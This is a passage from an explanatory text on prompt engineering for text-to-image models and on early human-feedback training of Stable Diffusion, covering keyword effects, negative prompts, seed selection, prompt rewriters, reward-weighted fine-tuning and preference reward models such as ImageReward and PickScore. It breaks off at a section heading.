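ArtStation is a website where professional illustrators show their work. A training picture with "trending on artstation" in its caption was probably a polished one that people admired. The denoising network learned to predict the noise in such pictures when those words were present, so adding the words to a prompt shifts each prediction towards that kind of picture. Classifier-free guidance then multiplies the shift. By the same logic, Oppenlaender advises users to imagine that the picture is already on the web and to write what people there would have written about it.

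One of his examples supports this explanation. The painter Zdzisław Beksiński had a recognisable style but never titled his works, and early systems struggled to draw a particular subject in that style. Beksiński's name was attached to the look of the paintings, but no words connected parts of them to objects.

But the explanation is an inference from how the models learn, and a keyword's fame on the web may not be its most important property. *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them* (Pavlichenko and Ustalov, 2022) estimated how much individual keywords contributed to attractive pictures. It found that "colorful background", which simply describes something visible, contributed most, ahead of favourites like "trending on artstation".

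### One request and its engineered version

*Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) pairs short prompts with longer versions. One short prompt describes a castle made out of white stone and covered in fire. The longer version keeps those words and adds six phrases, which fit Oppenlaender's types fairly well. The table gives only the likely effects, because nobody tested each phrase separately.

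| Addition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "rising smoke" | Adds content that the short prompt didn't mention, though it suits the fire |
| "dark fantasy" | Moves the picture towards fantasy illustration |
| "nighttime" | Darkens the sky, so that the flames stand out |
| "hyper realistic" | Adds fine surface detail |
| "by greg rutkowski" | Adds rich texture; users often treat the name as a quality booster, whatever style they want |
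| "trending on artstation" | Adds general polish |

The two example pictures for the short prompt have aesthetic scores of 5.43 and 6.06, and the two for the long prompt have 6.30 and 6.58. The CLIP scores are 0.24 and 0.29 for the short prompt and 0.30 and 0.27 for the long one, which is no clear change. Four pictures are too few to prove much, but one would expect this pattern from the list. None of the six phrases concerns the white stone, and if the model had drawn a grey castle with a fire next to it, they would have made the picture more attractive without correcting the mistake.

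### Better looks, same content

Keywords have their largest effects on a picture's looks. Pavlichenko and Ustalov, who worked at the crowdsourcing company Toloka, used a genetic algorithm to search for the best combination of the 100 most popular keywords. The algorithm started with an empty set and a set of the 15 most popular keywords. In each round, it took the two best sets, swapped a random segment between them and switched each keyword in or out with a probability of 1%. Crowd workers then compared pictures that Stable Diffusion had made from the same description with different keyword sets.

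After 56 sets of keywords, the average rank (56 is best) on 12 descriptions that the search had not used was 5.42 for no keywords, 12.50 for the 15 most popular keywords and 38.00 for the set that had done best during the search. So keywords help a lot, but the most popular ones are far from the best. The workers saw the description, but they were asked to choose the better-looking pictures, so the ranks are not evidence of how well the pictures followed the prompt.

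Some evidence suggests that keywords can make prompt following worse. Oppenlaender warns that adding many quality boosters makes the subject harder to control. Liu and Chilton found that a subject sometimes disappeared when it clashed with the style, as "website" did in styles older than computers. In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) took a sample of DiffusionDB prompts and compared the plain description with the version containing the user's own keywords. The keywords raised the average aesthetic score from 5.47 to 5.87 but lowered the CLIP match with the description from 0.28 to 0.26.

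Rewording repairs some content errors. Writing "fruit bat" instead of "bat" worked for DALL-E 2, and longer prompts worked for FLUX.1 dev, because the models could already draw the right picture but the original wording didn't produce it. But "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" is already clear. If the model hasn't learned to act on that kind of phrase, there may be no wording that works, even if the user adds detail or tries synonyms.

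### Negative prompts

A negative prompt is a separate text that lists what should not appear. It gives users a way around the model's trouble with negation, since they can leave "no umbrellas" out of the prompt and put "umbrella" in the negative prompt. The sampler then uses the negative prompt $n$ where classifier-free guidance normally uses the empty caption:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)\big].$$

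With $s$ above 1, each step moves away from the prediction for umbrellas and towards the prediction for the prompt.

Negative prompts can backfire. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) describes an "Inducing Effect", in which the negative prompt causes the unwanted object to appear. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) explains that the negative prompt can produce stronger guidance towards the object than the ordinary prompt does. A negative prompt that starts too early may also distort the structure of the picture. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* proposes applying it only in the middle of the denoising process. Even when it works, a negative prompt can only help to remove things and offers no direct way to add a missing dog.

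### Trying more seeds

The simplest technique is to keep the prompt and change the seed. Liu and Chilton repeated their comparison with nine seeds instead of nine phrasings, and this time the differences were significant (p < 0.01), though the annotators still agreed only slightly.

Seeds affect what a picture contains as well as how it looks. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for pictures of four objects, generated 480 pictures with each of five seeds, and used a vision-language model to count the objects. The best seed gave the right number 41.0% of the time and the worst 28.3%. On kinds of object outside that test, the best seed reached 38.3% and the worst 17.5%. Layout seems to explain the difference. A seed tends to put objects in the same areas whatever the prompt. Some seeds spread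 them over a grid with room for four, while others crowd them into a small region where some go missing.

Li and colleagues then tested 100 seeds, kept the three most accurate for each number and tried them on new prompts.

| Objects requested | Random seeds, % correct | Reliable seeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 29.2 | 39.2 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 21.7 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
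| Average | 37.5 | 43.0 |

The gain is large for three and four objects and tiny or absent for the other numbers. Finding these seeds took 30,000 pictures, far more than an ordinary user will make. Using only three seeds also limits the variety of the results. When Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on its own pictures from reliable seeds, average accuracy rose to 48.5%, and users could go back to random seeds.

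Without a list of good seeds, users have to keep generating pictures and checking them. If each picture has an independent chance $p$ of being right, it takes $1/p$ pictures on average to get one. That is a manageable three or four for the prompts with four objects, but about 17 for attribute binding, where Stable Diffusion 1.5 averages 6%. A program can check the pictures with a reward model, but the diffusion model still has to generate them. For some prompts, $p$ is so close to zero that trying more seeds is not worthwhile.

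### Promptist

If choosing the right keywords is a matter of knowledge, a language model can learn to do it. Hao and colleagues at Microsoft built Promptist, a small version of GPT-2 (117 million parameters) that rewrites a user's prompt for Stable Diffusion. Like InstructGPT, it was trained first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning.

For the demonstrations, Hao and colleagues collected 90,000 engineered prompts from Lexica, a search engine for Stable Diffusion pictures. To get the plain request behind each one, they removed or shuffled the keywords and had another language model rephrase the text. They then trained GPT-2 on the resulting 360,000 pairs to turn plain prompts into engineered ones.

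In the reinforcement-learning stage, Promptist writes a prompt $y$ for a request $x$, Stable Diffusion draws three pictures from $y$, and PPO adjusts Promptist to increase the average of

$$R(x,y)=\big[a(y)-a(x)\big]+\min\big(20\,c-5.6,\;0\big)-0.2\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $a$ is the score that an aesthetic predictor gives to the pictures from a prompt, so the first term measures the improvement in looks. $c$ is the CLIP match between the new picture and the user's original request. The last term is a KL penalty that keeps Promptist close to $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, the model from the demonstration stage. The training loop uses no new human judgments, although the aesthetic predictor was trained on human ratings.

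The middle term gives Promptist little reward for prompt following. At $c=0.28$ or above the term is zero, so a better match does not increase the reward. At $c=0.26$ it is −0.4, which a gain of more than 0.4 in aesthetic score outweighs. The results on DiffusionDB prompts are consistent with these incentives.

| Prompt | Aesthetic score | CLIP match with the request |
|---|---|---|
| User's plain request | 5.47 | 0.28 |
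| User's own engineered prompt | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Promptist after demonstrations | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Promptist after reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 0.26 |

Promptist's prompts raised the score for looks by 0.79 points, while the CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the request, fell slightly to 0.26. Hao and colleagues consider that relevant enough, and the users' own engineered prompts scored the same. But CLIP is a poor guide here because it often misses a colour on the wrong object. Three annotators generally preferred the pictures from Promptist's prompts to those from the plain requests, but they were also judging looks.

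Reinforcement learning helped most with unfamiliar prompts. It raised the average reward improvement from 0.28 to 0.48 on COCO photo captions, which the demonstrations didn't include, compared with 0.29 to 0.36 on DiffusionDB.

Promptist also leans towards artwork, as Lexica's prompts do. It adds phrases such as "digital painting" and "concept art" to "The roof is wet from the rain", which makes the prompt worse for someone who wanted a photograph.

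### Toloka's prompt writer

Toloka's *Improving Text-to-Image Models by Prompt Engineering with RLHF* describes a similar system that uses direct human feedback. Toloka first trained a larger GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, to expand short descriptions into prompts like those Stable Diffusion users write. For each description, Toloka then took the original prompt and three generated ones, made four pictures from each with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and had annotators choose the set that looked better. This produced 135,400 preferences covering 3,919 prompts.

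The reward model trained on these preferences predicts whether people will like an image from the description and prompt alone, without the image itself. It was right on 63% of held-out comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Toloka then used PPO to train the prompt writer to score well on this model. The predicted reward rose considerably, though Toloka cautions that the rise may come from PPO exploiting flaws in the reward model. The company shows some attractive examples but reports no test in which people compared the final system with the earlier stages.

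This is RLHF in the strict sense, but the feedback trains the prompt writer and leaves the image model unchanged. The method therefore also works on image models that outsiders can use but not retrain, such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. However, a prompt writer can only elicit pictures that the image model already makes for some wording.

Within that limit, a prompt rewriter can aim for the requested content if its instructions or reward favour it. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) reproduces instructions for a language model that receives earlier prompts and yes-or-no checks of whether each requested element appears in the picture. The model must then focus on the elements that failed the checks. Other systems expand short requests into long descriptions, and some current image products do this before the user sees anything.

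### What it costs the user

Prompt keywords take time to learn. Wang and colleagues repeat a comparison of prompt writers to wizards who collect spells without knowing why they work, and they note that beginners may not know phrases such as "volumetric lighting". In Oppenlaender's study, some people who sold their pictures kept their prompts secret.

The prompting techniques users learn may also be of little use on the next model. Hao and colleagues say that engineered prompts often don't work as well on other model versions, and Wang and colleagues note that the comma-separated keywords of Stable Diffusion prompts are less common in prompts for DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

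In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the improvement from a newer model depends on people adapting their prompts. They asked 1,893 people to recreate a target picture by writing at least ten prompts for either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, with a bonus for the best results. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target, measured by the similarity of the two pictures' CLIP vectors. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to the newer model.

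A third group used DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting their prompts, and this erased 58% of the improvement. GPT-4 typically added detail, which could easily be wrong because these users already had an exact picture in mind. The experiment shows how a rewriter can take control away from a user who knows what the picture should contain. It doesn't show that rewriting is harmful in general, since someone with only a vague idea might welcome the added detail.

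Automatic prompt writers may also need retraining for new image models. Promptist and Toloka's system both learned from pictures made by Stable Diffusion 1, and a different model could respond differently to the same keywords.

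## Why human feedback was proposed, and its first test on Stable Diffusion

Language models needed prompt engineering before image models did. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), users could get GPT-3 to do tasks with carefully engineered prompts. One technique, the few-shot prompt, puts a few worked examples before the request. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, needed much less prompt engineering, and its success led researchers to try human feedback on image models.

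### The argument from language models

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare responses from InstructGPT and GPT-3 to prompts from OpenAI's customers. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, so for these prompts, training on human judgments helped more than making the model over 100 times larger. Most of these contractors had also worked on the training data, which could have biased the comparison, but contractors who hadn't preferred InstructGPT about as often.

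The improvement carried over to requests that were very rare in the feedback data, such as questions about computer code and instructions in languages other than English. GPT-3 could do some of these tasks too, but only with more careful prompting.

Stable Diffusion seemed to have the same problem, because it too had learned to imitate web data rather than do what its user asks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *ImageReward* that image models get numbers, attributes and relations wrong because the web data is noisy and unlike the prompts people type. Feedback training also took relatively little compute and data, less than 2% of what the original training used in the case of InstructGPT, according to OpenAI.

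### Where the analogy is weaker

Most image models are trained in a single stage, on pictures and captions from the web, and lack the second stage that language models go through (*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, 2025). InstructGPT's second stage began with example responses that contractors had written. Contractors can't paint thousands of pictures, although photographs with accurate captions might be a partial substitute. Without such examples, feedback training starts from a model that may rarely draw what the prompt describes, so there are fewer good pictures to reward.

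People judge a picture by its looks as well as its content. Xu and colleagues had annotators rate each picture for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking it against others, and had to write rules for cases where these criteria conflicted. Responses from a language model also have to meet several standards, but the conflict is probably sharper for pictures. If a prompt asks for two green dogs, many people would choose a beautiful picture of one over a clumsy picture of two. A reward model trained on such choices learns that a beautiful picture can deserve a high score even with a dog missing. Researchers can avoid this by asking only whether the picture matches the prompt, but then the reward does not discourage ugly pictures.

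The effect of feedback may also depend on whether the model already has the ability a prompt requires. OpenAI suggests that RLHF "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompt engineering, and that it has limited capacity to teach new ones. If the same is true of image models, feedback should do little for prompts that Stable Diffusion gets wrong with every seed.

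Later evidence makes this limit look less strict. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, examined 31 prompts about spatial relations that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had never drawn correctly in 32 attempts. After reinforcement learning on other prompts, it drew them correctly 93% of the time. They think many relation prompts fail for the same reason, so learning from successes on some can fix the others. This still requires the model to succeed on some prompts.

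### Labelling 27,528 pictures

Lee, Liu and colleagues tried the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (February 2023). They built 2,774 prompts by combining 25 objects with 9 colours, 8 backgrounds and the numbers one to six. Typical prompts were "a green colored dog", "a dog on the moon" and "five white dogs in the city". Stable Diffusion generated 6 or 60 images for each prompt, depending on the category.

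Two people labelled the pictures. They saw three at a time, all for the same prompt, and marked each one "good" if it matched the prompt and "bad" if it didn't. They could skip any that were hard to judge. Lee and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels because the prompts were simple enough for a clear answer. They expected rankings to be more useful for artistic or open-ended prompts.

| Category | Pictures | Good | Bad | Skipped |
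|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 6,480 | 34.4% | 61.0% | 4.6% |
| Colour | 3,480 | 70.4% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Background | 2,400 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| Combination | 15,168 | 35.8% | 59.9% | 4.3% |

The paper reports that 46.5% of the pictures were good overall, but the figures for the four categories work out to about 42.6%. Either way, Stable Diffusion produced plenty of good pictures for feedback training, even for counting.

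These prompts are much easier than the hardest ones in GenEval. Each names a single kind of object, so none asks for a red cube and a blue sphere, or for one object to the left of another. Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost always fails on requests of these two kinds, and the experiment did not test whether feedback could help it with them.

### The reward model and its second task

The reward model uses CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt. A small network takes both vectors and outputs a score between 0 and 1. For a picture $x$, a prompt $c$ and a label $y$ (1 for good, 0 for bad), the main training loss is

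$$L_{\text{label}}=\mathbb E\big[(y-r(x,c))^2\big].$$

CLIP's own matching score is a fixed comparison of the two vectors, whereas this network can learn from the labels how to compare them.

The labels leave a gap, because each picture has a label for only one prompt. A reward model could do fairly well by learning that colour prompts usually succeed and counting prompts usually fail, without checking the picture closely. Lee and colleagues therefore gave it a second task, which they call prompt classification. For every good picture, a program writes several wrong prompts by changing words in the original, such as "blue dog" for a picture of a red dog. The reward model scores the picture against all $N$ prompts, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

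$$P(i\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,c_i)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,r(x,c_j)/T}} .$$

The second loss is $-\log P$ for the original prompt, and it has half the weight of the first. Lee and colleagues set $T=2$. Suppose the only candidates are the original prompt, "red dog", which scores 0.9 with the picture, and "blue dog", which scores 0.3. The original prompt then has a probability of 57%. Lowering the score for "blue dog" to 0.1 raises this to 60%, so the training pushes down the score for the wrong colour. The extra examples need no new human labels, and they make the score depend on the words of the prompt.

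To test the reward model, Lee and colleagues checked how often it gave the higher score to the picture that people preferred. It was more accurate than CLIP's matching score, and the second task improved it for both familiar and new prompts. On new prompts it was right about 80% of the time. Accuracy fell when they halved the number of pictures per prompt, so more labels would probably have helped. (Later projects collected far larger sets of judgments.)

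### Training on pictures weighted by reward

The last step changes the denoising network and leaves the text encoder frozen. Lee and colleagues minimise

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,c)\sim D_{\text{model}}}\big[-r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb E_{(x,c)\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big].$$

The first term is the reward-weighted likelihood. $D_{\text{model}}$ contains pictures that Stable Diffusion made, and the network learns to imitate them in proportion to their reward. A picture with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a reward of 0.1. Since nobody can compute $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ directly for a diffusion model, training in practice multiplies each picture's ordinary denoising loss by its reward.

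One can work out what the first term would achieve under ideal conditions. If the network could fit the weighted pictures perfectly, it would learn the distribution

$$p^*(x\mid c)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,r(x,c),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. Suppose that every correct picture has a reward of 0.9 and every incorrect one 0.1. A prompt that succeeds 34% of the time, the average for counting, would then succeed about 82% of the time. A prompt that succeeds 4% of the time would reach only 27%, and a prompt that never succeeds would stay at zero. Real training falls short of this because the reward model makes mistakes and the network doesn't fit perfectly. The rewards are also never negative, so the network still imitates bad pictures a little, and nothing in this term pushes it away from them.

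Lee and colleagues added 16,000 unlabelled pictures to the labelled ones and scored them with the reward model. The collection was still small. Each of the 10,000 training updates used 256 generated pictures, so the network trained on each picture about 60 times, which increases the risk of overfitting.

The second term is meant to limit the damage by continuing the network's ordinary training on $D_{\text{pre}}$, a set of 625,000 pictures from LAION-5B with high aesthetic scores. The idea comes from InstructGPT, where feedback training made GPT-3 worse at some academic language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this side effect an "alignment tax", and they greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the original training data. In an image model, the equivalent side effect is a loss of fidelity.

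### The vote of nine raters

Lee and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original on 120 prompts. Half used objects from the feedback data, and half used five objects that were not in it: bears, tigers, rabbits, roses and wolves. For each prompt, nine raters saw four pictures from each model without knowing which model had made which set. They judged which set followed the prompt better and which had higher fidelity, or declared a tie.

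The fine-tuned model won at least seven of the nine votes for prompt following on 50% of the prompts. The paper's introduction reports an improvement of up to 47%, which seems to be the difference between this 50% and the original model's share. If so, the original model won at least seven votes on about 3% of the prompts.

Counting had been the weakest single skill, and it improved most. Lee and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model received 69.4% of the votes on counting prompts, for both familiar and new objects. It received between 53% and 59% for colours and backgrounds. The training therefore carried over to new animals and flowers, much as InstructGPT's did to new kinds of instruction. However, the new prompts used the same sentence patterns, and the original model could already draw objects such as tigers.

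The results for fidelity are harder to interpret. The original model won at least seven votes on 15% of the prompts and the fine-tuned model on 10%, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a slight loss of fidelity. But when all the votes are averaged, the fine-tuned model leads by 45% to 36%. The shares in individual categories also have very wide margins, such as 53.9% plus or minus 39.4 points for familiar colour prompts. The raters evidently had trouble agreeing on which pictures looked better, and the vote alone doesn't establish that fidelity fell.

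For certain prompts, the fine-tuned model produced pictures that were oversaturated and didn't look like photographs. It also sometimes duplicated objects or produced nearly the same picture for different seeds. Lee and colleagues attribute the oversaturation to similar pictures that the labellers had marked as good. The labellers had mainly judged whether pictures matched their prompts, so they had little reason to reject one for garish colours.

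### FID and the cost in fidelity

A clearer sign of damage comes from the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a large group of generated pictures with a large group of real ones. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a vector of features. With $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ for the mean and covariance of the real pictures' vectors, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ for those of the generated pictures,

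$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower distance is better, and it is zero when the two groups have the same mean and covariance. Lee and colleagues computed it with 40,504 captions from COCO. They also measured the average reward on the 120 test prompts.

| Model | FID | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 13.97 | 0.43 |
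| Fine-tuned on labelled pictures only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned on labelled and unlabelled pictures | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuned on these and the pre-training pictures | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Training on the labelled pictures alone nearly doubled the FID. Adding the unlabelled pictures improved both the FID and the reward, and adding the pre-training pictures brought the FID most of the way back to its original value without lowering the reward. The final model's pictures were still somewhat further from real photographs than the original model's.

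Both columns have weaknesses. The reward comes from the same reward model used in training, so it will rise even if training partly exploits that model's mistakes. FID compares groups of pictures without checking any of them against its caption, and it can differ from people's judgments. When Xu and colleagues ranked six image models by FID and by human preference, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order. That is a small sample, and the researchers themselves were the judges. In this case, though, the FID scores are consistent with the sample pictures, which look poor when the network has trained on the labelled data alone.

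The table also lacks a control model trained on the same pictures, all weighted equally. This would have shown how much of the change came from the reward and how much from the extra training.

### Picking the best 4 of 16

A reward model can improve the results without fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues generated 16 pictures for each prompt with the original Stable Diffusion and kept the four with the highest reward. This is often called best-of-n selection or rejection sampling. If a third of the pictures for a counting prompt are correct, 16 attempts give about five correct ones, so a perfect reward model could choose four correct pictures.

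Selection did almost as well as fine-tuning. Against four random pictures from the same model, the selected pictures won at least seven of nine votes for prompt following on 46% of the prompts, compared with 50% for the fine-tuned model. The next table gives the average share of votes over all prompts, calculated from the results Lee and colleagues report for each category; the remaining votes were ties.

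| Comparison | Votes for prompt following | Votes for fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model against original | 61% to 12% | 45% to 36% |
| Best 4 of 16 against original | 57% to 13% | 39% to 30% |
| Fine-tuned model against best 4 of 16 | 38% to 26% | 35% to 38% |

In the direct comparison, the fine-tuned model won at least seven votes for prompt following on 20% of the prompts, and selecting pictures from the unchanged model did so on 10%. For fidelity, selection won at least seven votes on 20% of the prompts and the fine-tuned model on 3%. The selected pictures come from the unchanged model, so fine-tuning can't have degraded them.

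This makes selection the baseline that any feedback training should beat. It uses the same human judgments and leaves the model unchanged. Its drawback is that every request takes four times as much computation here, whereas fine-tuning is done only once. Xu and colleagues, who chose the best of 64 pictures in some of their examples, also consider selection too computationally demanding for practical use. With enough computing power, selection can also be applied to a fine-tuned model. It remains a strong competitor to newer training methods, since Zhang and Liu found that choosing among eight pictures recovers most of the gain from reinforcement learning on every skill except spatial relations.

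### Why this was not yet reinforcement learning

The experiment departs from strict RLHF only in its last step, which is closer to supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, the model would have kept generating new pictures as it trained. Lee and colleagues generated theirs once, from the original model, and trained on this fixed set. They also used no KL penalty.

They chose the simpler method because reinforcement learning usually takes a lot of tuning and engineering, but they expected full RLHF to produce better models for two reasons. The first was that full RLHF uses new pictures from the model as it improves. A fixed set shows only the successes and mistakes of the original model, so it can't reveal a new fault that appears during training. New pictures also let each round of training build on the last. Under the ideal conditions described earlier, a prompt that rose from 4% to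 27% in one round would reach about 77% after a second round on pictures from the improved model.

The other reason was the KL penalty, which they hoped would reduce overfitting to the reward model. Their pre-training term already limited how far the network changed, but it used web pictures and captions, which may have little to do with a prompt like "two green dogs in a city". A KL penalty compares the new model with the original on the prompts used in training, where the reward is making the two models differ.

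Neither change would make the reward model give garish colours lower scores if its labels had never penalised them. A KL penalty could still help, because it increases when the fine-tuned model produces pictures that the original model would rarely have produced, whatever their reward.

Within months, several of the same researchers followed with *DPOK* (2023), which replaced the fixed set with online reinforcement learning, in particular to fix the oversaturated pictures. *DPOK* reports that reinforcement learning raised the reward more than reward-weighted training did, which Black and colleagues also found. It also reports that KL regularization was more effective with fresh samples than with a fixed set.

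## How judgments of pictures become a reward

The prompts people type into image models mix content with styles and keywords. For these prompts, researchers mostly ask people to compare pictures instead of labelling each one good or bad, then fit a reward model to the comparisons. Four projects published datasets and reward models of this kind between March and June 2023.

### Collecting the comparisons

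Xu and colleagues took their prompts from DiffusionDB, using an algorithm that favours prompts similar to many others not yet covered by the selection. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, used the same collection but first had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence. About 15% of the original prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% include "artstation". Some are also contradictory, such as a request for a hyper-realistic Renaissance oil painting, so a rater can't decide whether a picture matches them. The drawback of rewriting is that the prompts are no longer quite what users type.

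In *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), users type their own prompts into a web app, which shows them two pictures at a time. The user picks one or declares a tie, and the app replaces the rejected picture with a new one. This continues until the user changes the prompt.

The hired annotators had more to do. Those working for Xu and colleagues rated pictures on scales from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for problems such as deformed bodies, which they found in about 21% of pictures. They then sorted the four to nine pictures for each prompt into five slots from best to worst, with at most two in a slot. Wu and colleagues had 57 contractors, none of them trained in art. In most of their data, a single contractor ranked each set of four pictures. Each ranking yields six pairs, so 107,515 rankings became 645,090 choices. The totals in the next table therefore overstate the amount of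 independent evidence.

| Dataset | Who judged | Prompts | Choices | Source of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Preference Dataset, version 1 | Users of a Stable Diffusion chat server | About 25,000 | About 25,000 | Stable Diffusion |
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | 8,878 | 136,892 | Stable Diffusion |
| Pick-a-Pic | App users, judging their own prompts | 37,523 | 583,747 | Several versions of Stable Diffusion |
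| Human Preference Dataset, version 2 | 57 contractors | About 108,000 | 798,090 | Nine models, plus photographs |

Pick-a-Pic has a similar problem. Over a third of its examples come from prompts that occur more than 50 times, so Kirstain and colleagues gave less weight to examples from frequent prompts.

### Fitting the score

The usual loss is the one Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. For a prompt $c$ and pictures $x_1$ and $x_2$,

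$$P(x_1\succ x_2\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(c,x_1)-r(c,x_2)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(c,x_1)-r(c,x_2))}} .$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first picture a score of 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 0.69. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person preferred the first picture, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the person preferred the second, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores more than twice as hard in the opposite direction. A careless click therefore does more harm on an easy pair than on a close one. Kirstain and colleagues treat a tie as half a vote for each picture, which draws the two scores together.

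Most of the 2023 reward models are versions of CLIP. *Human Preference Score* (2023) fine-tuned it on sets of two to four pictures, raising the similarity between the prompt and the picture the user chose and lowering it for the others. PickScore (trained on Pick-a-Pic) and Human Preference Score v2 do much the same with pairs. Like CLIP, all three compare a single vector for the prompt with one for the picture. They may therefore share CLIP's difficulty in matching colours to objects, unless the human choices included enough such cases to correct it.

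ImageReward uses BLIP, another network trained on pictures and captions, which combines the words with the picture through cross-attention before producing a score. When Xu and colleagues replaced BLIP with CLIP, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 63.0%. They also had to freeze 70% of BLIP's transformer layers to prevent overfitting, which suggests that even 136,892 comparisons is a small dataset for a network of this size. PickScore took less than an hour to train on eight A100 processors, so most of the cost of a reward model comes from collecting the judgments.

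### How often the scores agree with people

The standard test is again how often the reward model gives the higher score to the picture a person preferred. The next table combines results from Wu and colleagues, Kirstain and colleagues, and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025). The human figures in the last row show how well one person's choices predict another's.

| Accuracy (%) on test pairs from | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | Human Preference Dataset v2 |
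|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without fine-tuning | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 |
| Human Preference Score, first version | 61.2 | 66.7 | 77.6 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 70.5 | 79.8 |
| Human Preference Score v2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 |
| Another person | 65.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 |

Random guessing scores 50% in the first and third columns. It scores 56.8% in the Pick-a-Pic column because Kirstain and colleagues award half a point when either the prediction or the user's answer is a tie. CLIP scores 60.8% in that column, only 4 points better than guessing.

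Some of the reward models agree with people more often than two people agree with each other, which is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose each person picks the more popular of two pictures 80% of the time. Two people then agree only $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time, while a program that always picks the popular picture agrees with a person 80% of the time. A reward model trained on many people's choices learns something close to the popular answer. When Wu and colleagues compared single raters with the averaged ranking of all the raters, they agreed 85.0% of the time, slightly above the reward model's 83.3%.

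The columns also differ in difficulty. Wu and colleagues included weak models among their nine, and raters agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, an early OpenAI model, but only 65% of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Reinforcement learning requires the harder kind of judgment, because it compares pictures from the same model. A reward model that is 83% accurate on mixed pairs is probably much less accurate on these.

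### The writer of a prompt and the hired rater

Kirstain and colleagues argue that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what it was for. Someone who types "two green dogs in a city" may want a cartoon for a child's bedroom and will choose accordingly, but a stranger can't tell that from the prompt. The "experts" who scored 68.0% on Pick-a-Pic were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and their score was low for people who could see both the prompt and the pictures. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's 70.5% superhuman, but they make clear that these humans didn't know the user's intention. PickScore doesn't have that information either, but it was trained on half a million choices by such users, so its scores reflect what they tend to like.

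Hired raters can follow written criteria, and researchers can check their work, but they may not understand a prompt as its author did. Xu and colleagues gave their annotators machine translations of the prompts into Chinese and advised them to look up artists they hadn't heard of.

It isn't obvious whether users or raters are better judges of how well a picture follows its prompt. A user may accept a picture that leaves out half the prompt because it turned out well or because the missing half no longer matters. That choice is better evidence that the user is satisfied than that the picture follows the prompt. A rater instructed to compare the picture with the prompt comes closer to measuring how well they match, provided the instructions prioritize this over other qualities.

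The reward models transfer poorly between the two kinds of judge. PickScore's accuracy falls from 70.5% on its own test set to 62.9% on ImageReward's, and ImageReward reaches only 61.1% on Pick-a-Pic. But the datasets also differ in size, prompts and pictures, and Kirstain and colleagues leave open how much each difference contributes.

### One score for content and looks

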